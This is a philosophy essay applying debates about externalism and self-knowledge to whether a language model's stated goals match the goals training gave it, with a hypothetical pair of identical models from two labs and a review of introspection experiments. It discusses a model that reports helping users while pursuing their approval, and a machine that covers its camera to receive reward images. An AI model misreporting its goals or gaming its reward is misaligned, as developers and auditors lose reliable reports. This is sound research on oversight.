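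Burge's main evidence from psychology was David Marr's theory of vision. Marr wanted to explain how people recover solid shapes from flat images, although many shapes could produce the same image. He proposed that the visual system relies on assumptions that are generally true of its surroundings, for example that moving objects are usually rigid. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points that don't lie in one plane are enough to determine a rigid body's structure. Burge argued that Marr's theory identifies visual states partly by what normally causes them, so it would have assigned the same events in the eyes and brain different contents if other things had normally caused them. Egan doubts that Marr's theory describes visual states by their contents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Burge later relied on a more general argument, that perceptual states can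 represent an environment only if the perceiver has causal relations with it.

Burge's reply shows that a science of goals may classify them by their origins, but not that doing so would help explain what our paired models do. Egan makes a similar point about the coin. She accepts that particles can in principle be classified by their relation to something else, but argues that this classification explains nothing new. She adds that even if the twins behave differently, their surroundings could account for the difference without any difference in their mental states.

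Brian Loar's example of a diary casts doubt on whether wide content is needed to explain behavior. An entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We understand why the writer stayed ashore, and can predict what she will do tomorrow, without knowing whether she lives on Earth or Twin Earth. Giving two explanations, one about H₂O and one about XYZ, would obscure what the two cases have in common. Similarly, an engineer who reads that a model closed a valve because the water was cloudy can understand why it did so without knowing which planet the file came from.

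The internalist's argument is about what the models do now that they have their dispositions. Training history explains how they came to have them, and a developer who plans to train another model by one of the labs' methods needs to know this.

That argument also has a gap between steps 3 and 4. As *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* points out, the view that explanatory states depend only on what is inside does not by itself imply anything about their contents. Two models can share a pattern of activations that causes the same behaviour, even if the pattern is about different things in each. Fodor himself thought in 1980 that how a person is situated in the world fixes whom their thoughts refer to. To get from a shared state to a shared content, the internalist needs a kind of content that identical systems must share, which philosophers call narrow content.

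### Narrow content as a function

Stephen White and Fodor proposed defining narrow content by the job it has to do. Oscar and his twin share something that gives Oscar thoughts about H₂O on Earth and gives his twin thoughts about XYZ on Twin Earth. We can write this shared thing as a function $n$ from a setting $s$ to a wide content:

$$n(s)=\text{the wide content that the state has in setting } s.$$

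The setting has to include the place where the thinker acquired the concept. If Oscar flew to Twin Earth, his thoughts would at first still be about H₂O. For the reservoir pair, the relevant part of the setting is the liquid that the writers of the training texts called "water". If models can have goals about water, the function looks like this:

| Liquid in the writers' lakes | Wide content of the goal | Would clean H₂O in the tank achieve it? |
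|---|---|---|
| H₂O | H₂O stays clean | Yes |
| XYZ | XYZ stays clean | No |
| H₂O in some, XYZ in others | The liquid stays clean, whichever of the two it is | Yes |

The third row follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which says that if the stuff called "water" had turned out to be of two kinds, the word would have applied to both. Because the two models have equal weights, they have the same table, but their different pasts put them in different rows. An internalist can therefore accept Burge's verdict that the models' wide contents differ and still say that the models share a goal in the sense that explains their behaviour.

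This function does not tell us what would satisfy the goal until we add a setting. Fodor also conceded that we can't express it in English, because the English words we would use have wide contents. Chalmers's version of narrow content is meant to avoid the first problem. He defines it by the scenarios a thought endorses, where a scenario is a complete way the world might be, for all we can tell without experience. If we learned that our lakes had always held XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. The thought "the lakes contain water" therefore endorses both that scenario and the ordinary one. This approach requires describing every scenario without words like "water", and critics doubt that the remaining words are enough. Frank Jackson has also defended narrow content, against Robert Stalnaker's objection that how a thinker represents the world depends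 on surroundings as much as public language does.

For practical work on AI systems, Chalmers suggests replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". Such a description is a good guide to what both models will do at the waterworks on Earth but, like the indexical view that Burge rejected, it also gives them the same wide content.

The two labs are a harder case, because it isn't clear which fact should be the function's input. Both models have the same goal if the input is how the community uses "help", or if it is the list of scores, since the lists match. They have different goals only if the input is what the staff checked before entering each score.

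The model's own use of "water" suggests an input. If someone tells the model that the lakes have always held XYZ, it should conclude that water is XYZ, so its use of the word makes the reference depend on a fact about lakes. Nothing in the two-lab story indicates that the models have a goal that depends in this way on how their developers scored them. A machine could have such a goal. Petersen describes Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that aims to realise whatever values are described in a certain envelope. Two identical machines with different envelopes would share a narrow content, and the input would obviously be what is in the envelope.

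On White and Fodor's definition, nearly any function from settings to contents would count as a narrow content, including many that could not be the content of any mental state. We could define one that gives "the problem is solved" for Lab A's scoring procedure and "the user says yes" for Lab B's, but anyone who uses the scoring procedure as the input needs another argument for that choice, such as the teleosemantic one about selection.

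### Mirror Man

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue against narrow content in their book *Narrow Content* (2018). They agree that we could assign contents so that duplicates always match, but they doubt the result would have any theoretical use. At a minimum, they say, a thought's content and its circumstances should together determine whether the thought is true.

Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250", and only one of them is right. Their thoughts have the same narrow content and occur in the same world. A defender of narrow content can reply that truth also depends on who is thinking and when. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne respond with Mirror Man, whose brain halves mirror each other. Each half contains the thought "Kit is human", but in one half "Kit" refers to a person on his left, and in the other it refers to a wax replica on his right.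 The thinker, the time and the narrow content are the same, yet only one thought is true. They argue that adding location or other factors leads to further counterexamples, until the defender has to make truth relative to the individual thought, which they consider too much to accept.

Language models make Mirror Man less far-fetched. One network can handle two conversations at once, and two users might send it the same message about different people called Kit. Anandi Hattiangadi answers the original example by treating the halves of the brain as two thinkers. That answer works here if each conversation is a separate thinker, but not if the network is the thinker. Chalmers replies that a thought's content could depend on internal facts that include which particular thought it is. This would still be a kind of internalism, but it would allow exact duplicates to differ in content, so internalism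 would no longer guarantee that models with identical weights have the same goals.

The criticism is less damaging if narrow content only has to explain behaviour. The network will give both users the same reply, whichever Kit each means.

### The role of a word in reasoning

Conceptual-role theories identify a state's meaning with how it interacts with other states in reasoning and decisions. Ned Block, who set out a programme for such theories in 1986, intended them to capture narrow content. The idea is easiest to see with logical words. Suppose a thinker who believes P and believes Q tends to form the belief P\*Q, and a thinker who believes P\*Q tends to believe P and to believe Q. It is then reasonable to interpret \* as "and".

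Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply this approach to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that meaning comes largely from the relations among a system's internal states. On this view, we should find out what a model's states mean by studying how they relate to each other. We can't work this out from its training data or training objective, so the two labs' records are irrelevant.

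The approach lets internalists choose between contents that the training scores left open. Suppose we tell either model that a user is delighted with its answer about a tax form but that the answer is wrong. If the model concludes that it has not helped yet, its concept of help is closer to solving problems than to pleasing people. Both models would conclude this, including the one Lab B trained on users' satisfaction.

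The usual objection is that conceptual role alone does not determine reference. "Water" has the same role in Oscar's reasoning as in his twin's, but the word refers to a different liquid for each of them, so their thoughts have different truth conditions. Block regarded conceptual role as helping to determine content and left open whether it was a kind of content. Conceptual role may fully determine the content of "and", and "help" seems closer to "and" than "water" is, because it has no hidden chemical nature. But even "help" applies to particular events, and a list of inferences does not by itself connect the word to them.

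Another difficulty is that a state's meaning might depend on all its inferential relations to other states. Almost any further training would then change the meaning of almost every state, and we could not say that a model kept its goal of helping users while it learned more about tax forms. To avoid this, someone who thinks content is fixed from inside has to say which inferences matter, which is hard to do.

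### Reading goals off behaviour

Interpretationists ask which beliefs and goals make the best sense of a system's behaviour as a whole. In 1974 David Lewis described the task as working out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, given all the facts about him as a physical system. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. In both versions, the basic principle is roughly that a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true.

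An interpreter can use this principle to test the two labs' models in cases where solving a problem and pleasing the user conflict. The best explanation is that both models aim to solve problems if they keep correcting mistakes even when this annoys people, and that they aim to please if they leave a wrong answer uncorrected when the user is happy with it. The same result must apply to both models, so an interpretationist who sees them correct mistakes will say that Lab B produced a model that aims to solve problems, even though it rewarded user satisfaction.

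Petersen applies similar reasoning to a machine that gets a reward when its camera shows large piles of paperclips. Its goal might be to carry out its designers' intentions, to make paperclips, or just to receive certain images. If it tapes a picture of paperclips over its camera, its goal seems more likely to be receiving the images. Petersen suggests that a machine with several kinds of reward, which also depend on the feel of wire and the sound of clips landing on the pile, would more plausibly have a goal about paperclips. He draws on Daniel Dennett's view that the more ways a system has of detecting and responding to changes in its surroundings, the fewer interpretations fit it.

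Dennett's point also shows why interpretationism need not be internalist. An interpreter has to describe what a system does to things around it. If each reservoir model had stayed where it was trained, the best explanation of one would mention H₂O and the best explanation of the other would mention XYZ, even though their weights are identical. With both at waterworks on Earth, an interpreter who considers only their present work will say that both aim to keep H₂O clean. This conclusion differs from Burge's, but it still makes content depend on something outside the models. An interpreter who also has to make sense of the texts the imported model was trained on may agree with Burge.

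The best interpretation may also not be unique. W. V. Quine and Davidson worried that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence equally well, and *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies this worry to AI systems. For instance, a model that leaves a wrong answer uncorrected may want to please the user, or it may want to solve the problem and believe that the answer is right. More tests can rule out many such alternatives, but perhaps not all.

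### What a complete record of the inside would contain

Chalmers has proposed a long-term project he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take the facts about an AI system's computation and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Existing methods of reading a network's activations recover only fragments of such a log.

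Suppose someone knew every weight and activation in the two labs' models and had unlimited time to calculate. They could work out what either model would do with any input, how its states depend on one another, and whether it would correct a delighted user. They would make the same log entries for both models, without learning which liquid the training texts were about or what a score of 1 had recorded.

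Chalmers also lets the interpreter use facts about the network's environment and history, which he counts among the computational facts. Whether the history should change the log depends on the theory of content. If Lab B's model reliably corrects delighted users, its goal may be to satisfy users according to teleosemantics, but to solve their problems according to a theory based on the effects of its states. Chalmers expects a good theory to combine the information a state carries with how the system uses it, but he says nobody has a complete one.

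The log's contents should also depend on what we want it for. Fodor describes a man, John, who wants to meet a woman who lives next door, although he may believe she lives in Latvia. We need to know how John thinks of her to predict what he will do, because he won't ring his neighbour's bell if he thinks she is abroad. But whether he has got what he wanted depends on whom he has actually met. Fodor thought we need both ways of classifying thoughts, but that only the one based on how people represent things to themselves would explain behaviour.

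For the paired models, the weights and inputs are enough to predict each reply, apart from the random choices. A developer deciding whether to release Lab B's model mainly needs to know what it will do when honesty would disappoint a user, and the training records can't add anything to a complete answer from the weights. But predicting that the model will give a wrong answer about a tax form and delight the user does not tell the developer whether the model has achieved its goal. That depends on what counts as achieving it, and the argument from causal explanation gives no reason to think the weights alone determine this.

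## Burge on self-knowledge: whether a report shares the content of the goal it reports

If a goal's content depends on training history, a developer needs Lab B's records to find out whether Lab B's model aims to solve users' problems or to get them to say yes. The model doesn't have those records, but it writes "My goal is to help users" without looking anything up, as a person says "I want some water" without consulting a chemist. Externalism makes even the person's statement puzzling, because if what Oscar thinks depends on the chemistry of the liquid in his lakes, and he knows no chemistry, he seems not to know what he thinks.

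Paul Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, considers three ways people might know their own thoughts: by inference, by looking inwards, or on no basis at all. Inference is too slow, because someone who thinks "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias" knows at once that they thought it, before the thought has affected any behaviour they could observe. It also leads to a regress, because to infer one of their beliefs from another, a person must already know that they have the other. Looking inwards doesn't help if externalism is true, since some of the facts that determine content are outside the thinker. As *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) explains, Boghossian also argues that if we knew our thoughts on no basis, we would know all of them and never be wrong, which is not so. He calls this a paradox and doesn't conclude that we are ignorant of our own minds. But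 according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Content and Justification*, he later still held that we have no satisfactory account of how we know our own thoughts if externalism is true.

A model likewise could not work out which lab's goal it has from its earlier replies, or from its activations if it can somehow detect them.

### Slow switching and Burge's reply

Burge answered this worry in 1988 and illustrated it with an example. Someone secretly moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. As he lives there, his word "water" and the thoughts he expresses with it gradually come to be about XYZ instead of H₂O. Philosophers call this slow switching. Oscar doesn't notice the change, and he can't tell by reflection which liquid he is thinking about. It seems to follow that he doesn't know what he is thinking.

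Burge denies that it follows. He considers the judgement "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." Oscar can't make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, so making it makes it true. Burge calls such judgements self-verifying. The thought Oscar describes is part of the judgement, so whatever determines the content of one also determines the content of the other.

We can write $c_h(s)$ for the content of an inner state $s$, given the thinker's surroundings and history $h$. Oscar's judgement reuses $s$, so the thought it ascribes to him has the content $c_h(s)$, as does the thought he is having. The two match whatever $h$ is, so Oscar doesn't need to know $h$ to get it right. Bernecker (2025) makes the same point in *Remembering Memory*, saying that the judgement automatically includes the content of the thought it is about.

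Burge also compares self-knowledge with perception. People can know by looking that they have a coin in their hand without first investigating everything that makes such knowledge possible. But the coin is separate from the judgement about it, so a good counterfeit could cause a mistake. A self-verifying judgement can't pick out the wrong thought, because it contains the thought it is about.

Oscar still lacks comparative knowledge, meaning that he can't say whether his thought is about H₂O rather than XYZ. Anthony Brueckner argues that this undermines the rest of Oscar's self-knowledge. If I know that I am thinking about water, I should also know that I am not thinking about the liquid on Twin Earth, and I don't. Jackman answers in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that people know their parents when they see them, even though they couldn't tell their parents from exact doubles on another planet.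 That seems right for everyday purposes, but it is less reassuring when someone has a practical reason to ask which of two contents a thought has, as a developer does with the two labs' models.

### Thinking and wanting

Burge's example uses "thinking" in a very weak sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, to think that water is wet in this sense is only to have some mental state with that content, which need not be a belief. For some attitudes, judging that one has the attitude guarantees that one has it. Someone who sincerely judges "I hereby judge that water is a liquid" does judge that water is a liquid. But *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* lists several attitudes for which Boghossian showed that this guarantee fails. They include standing beliefs and desires, because nobody acquires a lasting desire just by judging that they have it. They also include fear, even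 when it is a passing episode. The guarantee also fails for judgements about past thoughts, since thinking something now doesn't make it true that one thought it yesterday.

A goal report is a statement about a want or something like one. "I want users to get help" contains the content that users get help, and a speaker who understands the sentence has that content in mind but may not want users to get help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Self-Knowledge* describes Kate, whose therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. She believes him and sincerely says that she distrusts her mother, although she trusts her. Like the therapist, a developer that trains a model to write "My goal is to help users" could be leading it to report an attitude it doesn't have.

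Burge's guarantee therefore covers the part of a goal report that safety researchers worry about least. If a model has thoughts at all, its judgment that it is thinking about helping users could be guaranteed to be correct. The guarantee doesn't establish whether the model aims to help them, merely represents that its developers want it to, or is describing a fictional assistant.

In a later paper, discussed in Larkin's *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, Burge offered a broader account that does apply to beliefs and wants. When people reason critically, they review their own attitudes and revise any that turn out to rest on bad reasons. This review could not make their thinking more reasonable unless their judgements about their own attitudes were reasonable, so Burge holds that they are entitled to those judgements without further evidence. He adds that such judgements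 go wrong only when something is wrong with the thinker, whereas perception can fail through bad luck alone.

Larkin objects that this proves too much. If a person's judgement "I believe there is a table in front of me" must be true for the reasoning to work, then the belief about the table is just as necessary for the reasoning. The person would be entitled, for the same reason, to believe the table is there without looking.

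Even if Burge can meet this objection, his account would support a model's goal reports only if the model's conclusions about its goals changed what it pursued. Suppose a model writes that it should stop flattering users but keeps flattering them. Then it did not review the state that guides its replies. A person who did this would lose some of their usual authority about what they want, and there seems to be no reason for a model to keep more.

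### When the word and the goal have different sources

Burge's reply also requires the report to reuse the state it describes. Oscar's judgement automatically reuses that state, but a goal report might not. A network could have one state $u$ that leads it to write "help" in the right sentences, and another state $g$ that steers its outputs towards an outcome. The report would ascribe a goal with the content $c_h(u)$, while the goal's actual content would be $c_h(g)$. The two contents may be the same for some histories $h$ and differ for others.

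In the two-lab case they could differ for one model and not for the other. This is an inference that combines the theories of several philosophers, and it needs four premises:

1. The models' words and goals have content, which depends partly on their history.
2. "Help" in the report gets its ordinary meaning from human text. In this sense, a user with a wrong answer about a tax form has not received help, even if the user is delighted.
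3. The content of a goal is the outcome that training selected for. On this teleosemantic view, Lab A's model aims at solved problems and Lab B's at users who say yes.
4. The state behind the word "help" is not the state that steers the model's replies.

Lab A's model therefore makes a true statement about its goal and Lab B's model makes a false one, even though they have the same weights and use the same words. The scores affected the content of $g$ but not of $u$, so changing what the staff measured changed the goal but not what the report meant. Lab B's model would not be lying, because lying requires some inner difference between what a speaker believes and what it tells others, and Lab B's model has the same inner states as Lab A's.

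Internalists and people who infer goals from behaviour will reject premise 3. They hold that the two models share a goal, and that the report is true of both or of neither.

Premise 4 is a factual claim about how networks work, and it may be false. If a single pattern of activations both produces the word "help" and steers the replies, Burge's reply applies, and the report has the same content as the goal. But premises 2 and 3 then imply different contents for that pattern in Lab B's model. If human text determines the content, the pattern is about helping, and the scores did not determine the goal. If the scores determine it, both the pattern and the model's word "help" are about users saying yes. The model's report would then be true, but it would mislead every user who read it as English.

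A report can therefore match a model's goal without being informative. Suppose a model could write, "My goal is whatever outcome this state of mine is steering towards." That report would be true of both models, but a reader would learn nothing about either from it.

### Boghossian's memory argument

Boghossian thinks that even Burge's self-verifying judgements fall short of knowledge. Suppose someone tells Oscar that agents have moved him back and forth several times, but not when. He can't work out whether last year's thoughts about "water" concerned H₂O or XYZ. As *Deference and Self-Knowledge* quotes him, Boghossian sees only two explanations: "either S has forgotten or he never knew." The argument has these steps:

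1. If Oscar forgets nothing, he still knows this year what he knew last year.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He does not know this year what he was thinking last year.
4. So he did not know it last year either.

Burge rejects step 3 because he holds that memory can preserve the content of a past thought. When Oscar recalls what he was thinking last year, his thought has the same content it had then. He doesn't need to identify the liquid now, just as he didn't need to then. He still can't tell the thought from its counterpart on the other planet, but he couldn't when he first had it.

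Peter Ludlow once defended a very different account, on which memory presents the past in terms that suit the thinker's present surroundings. On this account, a man who learned on Earth that people can drown in water needs to remember, after the switch, that they can drown in XYZ. He would then lose the old content without forgetting anything in the ordinary sense, so step 1 would be false. Brueckner also rejects step 1, but for another reason. Someone may know that there is a barn nearby and then drive into a district full of fake barn fronts. The driver has forgotten nothing but may no longer know that there is a barn nearby. These replies leave Boghossian's conclusion poorly supported, though Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that both sides have overlooked scientific findings about memory.

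A chatbot may have nothing like Oscar's memory. If its weights stay fixed, it can recover last month's goal only by reading a stored note, such as "My goal is to keep the water clean." If it takes the words to mean what they meant when an earlier version wrote them, it would preserve the old content, as Burge's kind of memory does. If it takes them to mean what they mean for it now, the content might shift as Ludlow described, so an agent that works from its own notes could misreport its earlier goal even if the notes haven't changed.

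Sanford Goldberg's version of the argument needs no premise about memory. He argues that if people recognise several relevant interpretations of their own words, and have nothing to help them choose, they don't know what they are saying. Suppose an engineer truthfully tells one of our models that it came from either Lab A or Lab B, and explains what each lab measured. Unlike Oscar, the model can describe both possibilities, because it has learned from human text to distinguish solving a problem from pleasing someone. But if teleosemantics is right, nothing inside the model would let it work out which of the two goals it has. Brueckner would answer that it lacks only comparative knowledge, but that is the knowledge the engineer needs.

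### Relevant alternatives

Many externalists think it is enough to reply that most people have never been to Twin Earth, because knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. A driver on an ordinary country road knows that a building is a barn without checking that it isn't a painted front. Ordinary people likewise know their thoughts without ruling out that they have been secretly moved between planets. Ted Warfield points out that slow switching shows at most that a person could lack self-knowledge in unusual circumstances, not that externalism rules it out for everyone.

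Ludlow replies that switches are quite common. An American who settles in Britain may start to mean something else by "chicory" without realising it. Philosophers in different circles use "pragmatism" for similar but distinct theories, and someone who moves between circles may not notice the change in meaning. When many coins are counterfeit, even a person holding a genuine one has to rule out that it is fake. Likewise, if content often changes unnoticed, a person has to rule out such a change even for thoughts whose content has stayed the same.

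Jackman thinks Ludlow overestimates how often this happens. A few weeks in England would not change what an American means by "chicory", although years of talking about the vegetable there might. He also argues that internalists have a worse problem. If Burge's patient had his own concept, tharthritis, until the doctor corrected him, he is wrong about his own past thought when he says he used to have a false belief about arthritis. Internalists who take this view must hold that people make the same mistake whenever they accept a correction. This is a good reason not to count self-knowledge in favour of internalism.

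### Can retraining switch a goal?

Fine-tuning resembles a slow switch in that a model's goal may change without the model being able to tell. One large difference is that fine-tuning alters the weights, so if the model has a different goal afterwards, an internalist can explain the new goal by the change inside the model. In Oscar's case, the content of his thoughts changes because his surroundings do.

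In a closer parallel, Lab A's staff score the first half of training by checking whether problems were solved, and a contractor scores the second half by asking users whether they are satisfied. The two methods always give the same scores, so the model's weights, activations and replies are the same as they would have been if the staff had stayed. According to teleosemantics, the model's goal halfway through training is to solve problems. By the end, users' satisfaction is arguably the goal's content, because it has caused the more recent scores.

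It isn't obvious when such a switch would be complete, or what would result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, Oscar's new concept might replace the old one, or he might have both and use them on different occasions. He might also have one concept that covers both liquids, or there might be no fact about which concept he is using. Jane Heal points out that a recent arrival who tried to explain "water" would mention both last week's bath on Earth and the glass now on the table. She suggests that the switch is complete when samples from the new planet have become the standard for applying the word.

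For a goal, the counterpart would be that the contractor's scores have come to explain why training kept the state. That might never happen if the model was already getting nearly the top score when the contractor arrived. Its score would then have been close to the baseline, so each later update would have been tiny, and the original staff's checks would still explain most of why the model has the state.

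Companies change their scoring between versions of a model, as OpenAI did when it added user ratings to GPT-4o's rewards. That change showed in the model's replies, so it was not a pure slow switch. But it shows that a model trained partly on approval is a real alternative, or in Ludlow's terms a counterfeit already in circulation, unlike a man carried by agents to another planet. The reply from relevant alternatives therefore defends people's knowledge of their own thoughts much better than it defends a model's knowledge of its goal.

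The meaning of the model's words is more stable than its goal. Developers change how they score a model more readily than English speakers change what they mean by "help", and each new version still learns the word mostly from human text. A model that is retrained every few months could therefore keep producing the same sentence, with the same meaning, while the goal the sentence is supposed to describe changes several times. The model could learn of these changes from its developers' documents, as Oscar could from the government's files, but not by reflection.

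### McKinsey's argument, for a model

McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, finds the opposite fault with Burge's position. If externalism is true and Oscar can know his own thoughts just by thinking, he can know too much. Let $E$ be the fact about Oscar's surroundings on which his thought depends, for example that water exists. Burge would accept all three of these claims:

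1. Oscar can know, just by thinking, that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. His thinking that water is wet depends on $E$.
3. Nobody can know $E$ just by thinking.

But if Oscar knows what he is thinking, and knows that such a thought implies $E$, he can deduce $E$ without leaving his armchair.

Burge argues in his defence that one thing can depend on another in a way that thinking alone can't reveal. Oscar could not have existed without his mother, but he can't deduce her existence from his own. McKinsey replies that every state Oscar is in, including his headaches, depends on his mother in this sense, so externalism would be trivially true of all of them. To be interesting, McKinsey argues, externalism must be a claim about what it means to say that someone is thinking that water is wet, and we can discover what follows from a meaning just by thinking.

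The argument can easily be adapted to a model. Suppose a model could know, without consulting any records, that its goal is to solve users' problems. Suppose it also knew that a model has this goal only if training selected for solved problems. It could then deduce that its developers' scores depended on whether problems were solved, and an auditor without access to the records could find this out by asking it. This can't be right, because Lab B's model would go through the same steps in the same words and give a false answer about the scores.

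One good reply is that we cannot know the link between thought and surroundings just by thinking. Brueckner observes that the Twin Earth story shows that contact with water is enough for having thoughts about it, but not that it is necessary. McKinsey's supporters weaken $E$ to "either water exists, or a community with the concept does". But Burge's chemist reaches the concept by theory alone, without needing water or such a community. Larkin adds that we would have to investigate our surroundings to find out whether a particular concept of ours depends on them.

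This reply is partly convincing when applied to a model. The model's deduction would not start from self-knowledge alone, because it would also rely on teleosemantics, a disputed theory of content, and on evidence that the model had been trained at all. But even if the model learned the theory from a book, reading philosophy should not enable it to find out what a particular lab's staff wrote in a spreadsheet.

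Martin Davies and Crispin Wright answer this by arguing that a valid deduction may give nobody a new reason to believe its conclusion, because the reasons for accepting the premises already take the conclusion for granted. On Wright's account, people's judgements about their own thoughts are reasonable by default, unless something suggests that their circumstances are abnormal. A model's report that its goal is to solve problems would similarly rest on the assumption that its scores had tracked solved problems. Once the auditor mentions Lab B, the model is no longer entitled to that assumption, and the deduction can't restore the entitlement.

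According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics object that Davies and Wright concede too much, because even a default warrant for $E$ would warrant a claim about the outside world without investigation. That is a problem for a general theory of knowledge, but it matters less to an auditor, who wants evidence about the scores and will not get it from an assumption.

Mark Rowlands suggests a more modest kind of self-knowledge, in which Oscar may know by reflection only that if $E$ holds, he is thinking that water is wet. A model could likewise report, "If my scores recorded whether problems were solved, my goal is to solve them." If teleosemantics is true, both labs' models could write this sentence and be right. The developer could then determine from the records whether the condition held.

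### The dispute about machine introspection

Some philosophers doubt that a model's statements about itself could ever be self-knowledge, whatever their content. Cappelen and Dever (2024) are more optimistic than the arguments so far would suggest. In *Introspective Machines*, they argue that language models may introspect, and may even do it better than people, because their ability to find patterns could give them a better theory of how minds work. They reject several objections, including that fixed weights can't track changing mental states and that reinforcement learning distorts self-reports. A better theory of minds might well help a model interpret its own behaviour, but it wouldn't help the model find out which of the two labs' goals it has.

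Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, deliberately use an undemanding definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the description. Their example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. A model wrote a passage and then judged from its style whether the temperature had been low or high. It could recognise a low setting but needed extra prompting to recognise a high one.

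Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, denies that the model's estimate is introspection. If someone rereads their own muddled paragraph about elephants and concludes that its writer must have been anxious, they are interpreting a text, as they could with a stranger's paragraph. Introspection is different, because a person who feels hungry doesn't have to ask, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" The model's estimate leaves that question open, since it rests on words that anyone could have written or read.

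Zakharova also argues that a model lacks a lasting subject, someone who has the mental states and continues to exist while examining them. Different machines may process successive messages in a conversation, and a written record connects them. She follows Jonathan Birch in holding that such a record doesn't provide the kind of continuity that makes a person the same subject over time. Even Derek Parfit, who thought there was no deeper self behind our experiences, required memories, beliefs and desires that cause one another in the right way for this continuity.

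This objection matters more for goals, which something must last long enough to pursue, than for Burge's self-verifying judgements, which are over in a moment. The thread of processing that Chalmers proposes as the speaker might last long enough to pursue a goal within one conversation, although Birch and Zakharova would doubt that a chat history can unify a subject. Zakharova considers the suggestion that a brief subject is enough, and replies that its judgements would still rest on public text.

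Her criticism of the temperature test is convincing, but it applies only when a model has no better source than its own output. She accepts that networks may have rich inner states, and these could affect a report without first appearing as text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports limited evidence of this from experiments that altered such states directly. She also objects that the undemanding definition covers ordinary self-monitoring, which many systems do without introspecting. That is a fair complaint about the word "introspection", but a developer may not care what a model's access to its goal is called, provided that the goal shapes the report.

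Even then, Burge's guarantee requires more than the goal causing the report. A goal state might reliably cause the sentence "My goal is to help users" without giving the sentence its content. If teleosemantics is right, the goal of Lab B's model could cause the model's report in this way, and the report could still be false.

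## What experiments show about the link between self-reports and goals

A goal can cause a report without giving the report its content. When a model says "My goal is to help users", we can therefore ask whether a goal helped produce the sentence and, if so, whether it is the goal the sentence describes. Researchers can test for the causal link by giving a model a preference they have chosen, or by altering its activations, and then asking it about itself. Few of these experiments study goals directly, so we need to consider what each result shows about goals.

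### Reports of trained preferences

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to have particular habits, such as making risky decisions, and then asked the models about themselves. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that the models could describe these habits. This suggests a link between a model's habits and its descriptions of them, but a model might also have inferred what kind of choices it was meant to make.

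Dillon Plunkett and colleagues ran an experiment that made guessing much harder. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call it the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. Plunkett's team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each choice was between two items of the same kind, such as two refrigerators, described by five numerical attributes. A program drew random weights between −100 and 100 to set how much each attribute mattered to each person. The training data contained only the resulting choices.

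Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in a separate conversation, how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights that drove the models' choices at 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The original models, which could rely only on common sense, scored 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for new kinds of choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may also have stored a fact about the model's preferences. The model could then look up that fact when asked, without using the process that makes its choices.

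*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looked for the mechanism behind self-reports. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would choose, and saved copies of the model at checkpoints during training. For part of the training, the model acted on preferences that it could not yet describe accurately. At checkpoint 1,000, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

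To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from one layer at a time. The later copy relied on layers five or six places closer to the input than the earlier copy did. The researchers suggest that reports become accurate once the preferences are stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce words to use them. In a smaller model with 40 layers, restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers also made the reports markedly more accurate.

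Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the network. Both add-ons in a pair learned the same new character's preferences, but one was attached to the early copy and the other to the late copy. For each add-on, they estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means they are the same, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

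The argument that Lab B's model misreports its goal assumed that the state behind the word "help" is separate from the state that steers the model's replies. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, the states behind choosing and reporting were largely separate at one stage of training and overlapped more at a later one. The assumption could therefore be true of one version of a model and false of the next.

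The measure can't yet show whether an individual model reports accurately, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped. The preferences were also very simple, and the model was choosing for fictional characters, so it may not have had any of these preferences as its own goal. Results also varied with model size and type. The reports of two smaller Qwen models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and a large Gemma model learned to report accurately without the delay.

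The experiment is good evidence of a causal link, but it does not test content. A report counted as accurate if, for example, the number it gave for "noise" matched the influence of the noise figures in the prompts. Because there were no real washing machines, the experiment could not show whether the preference was about noise or only about a number in a certain place in the text.

### False confessions and concealed beliefs

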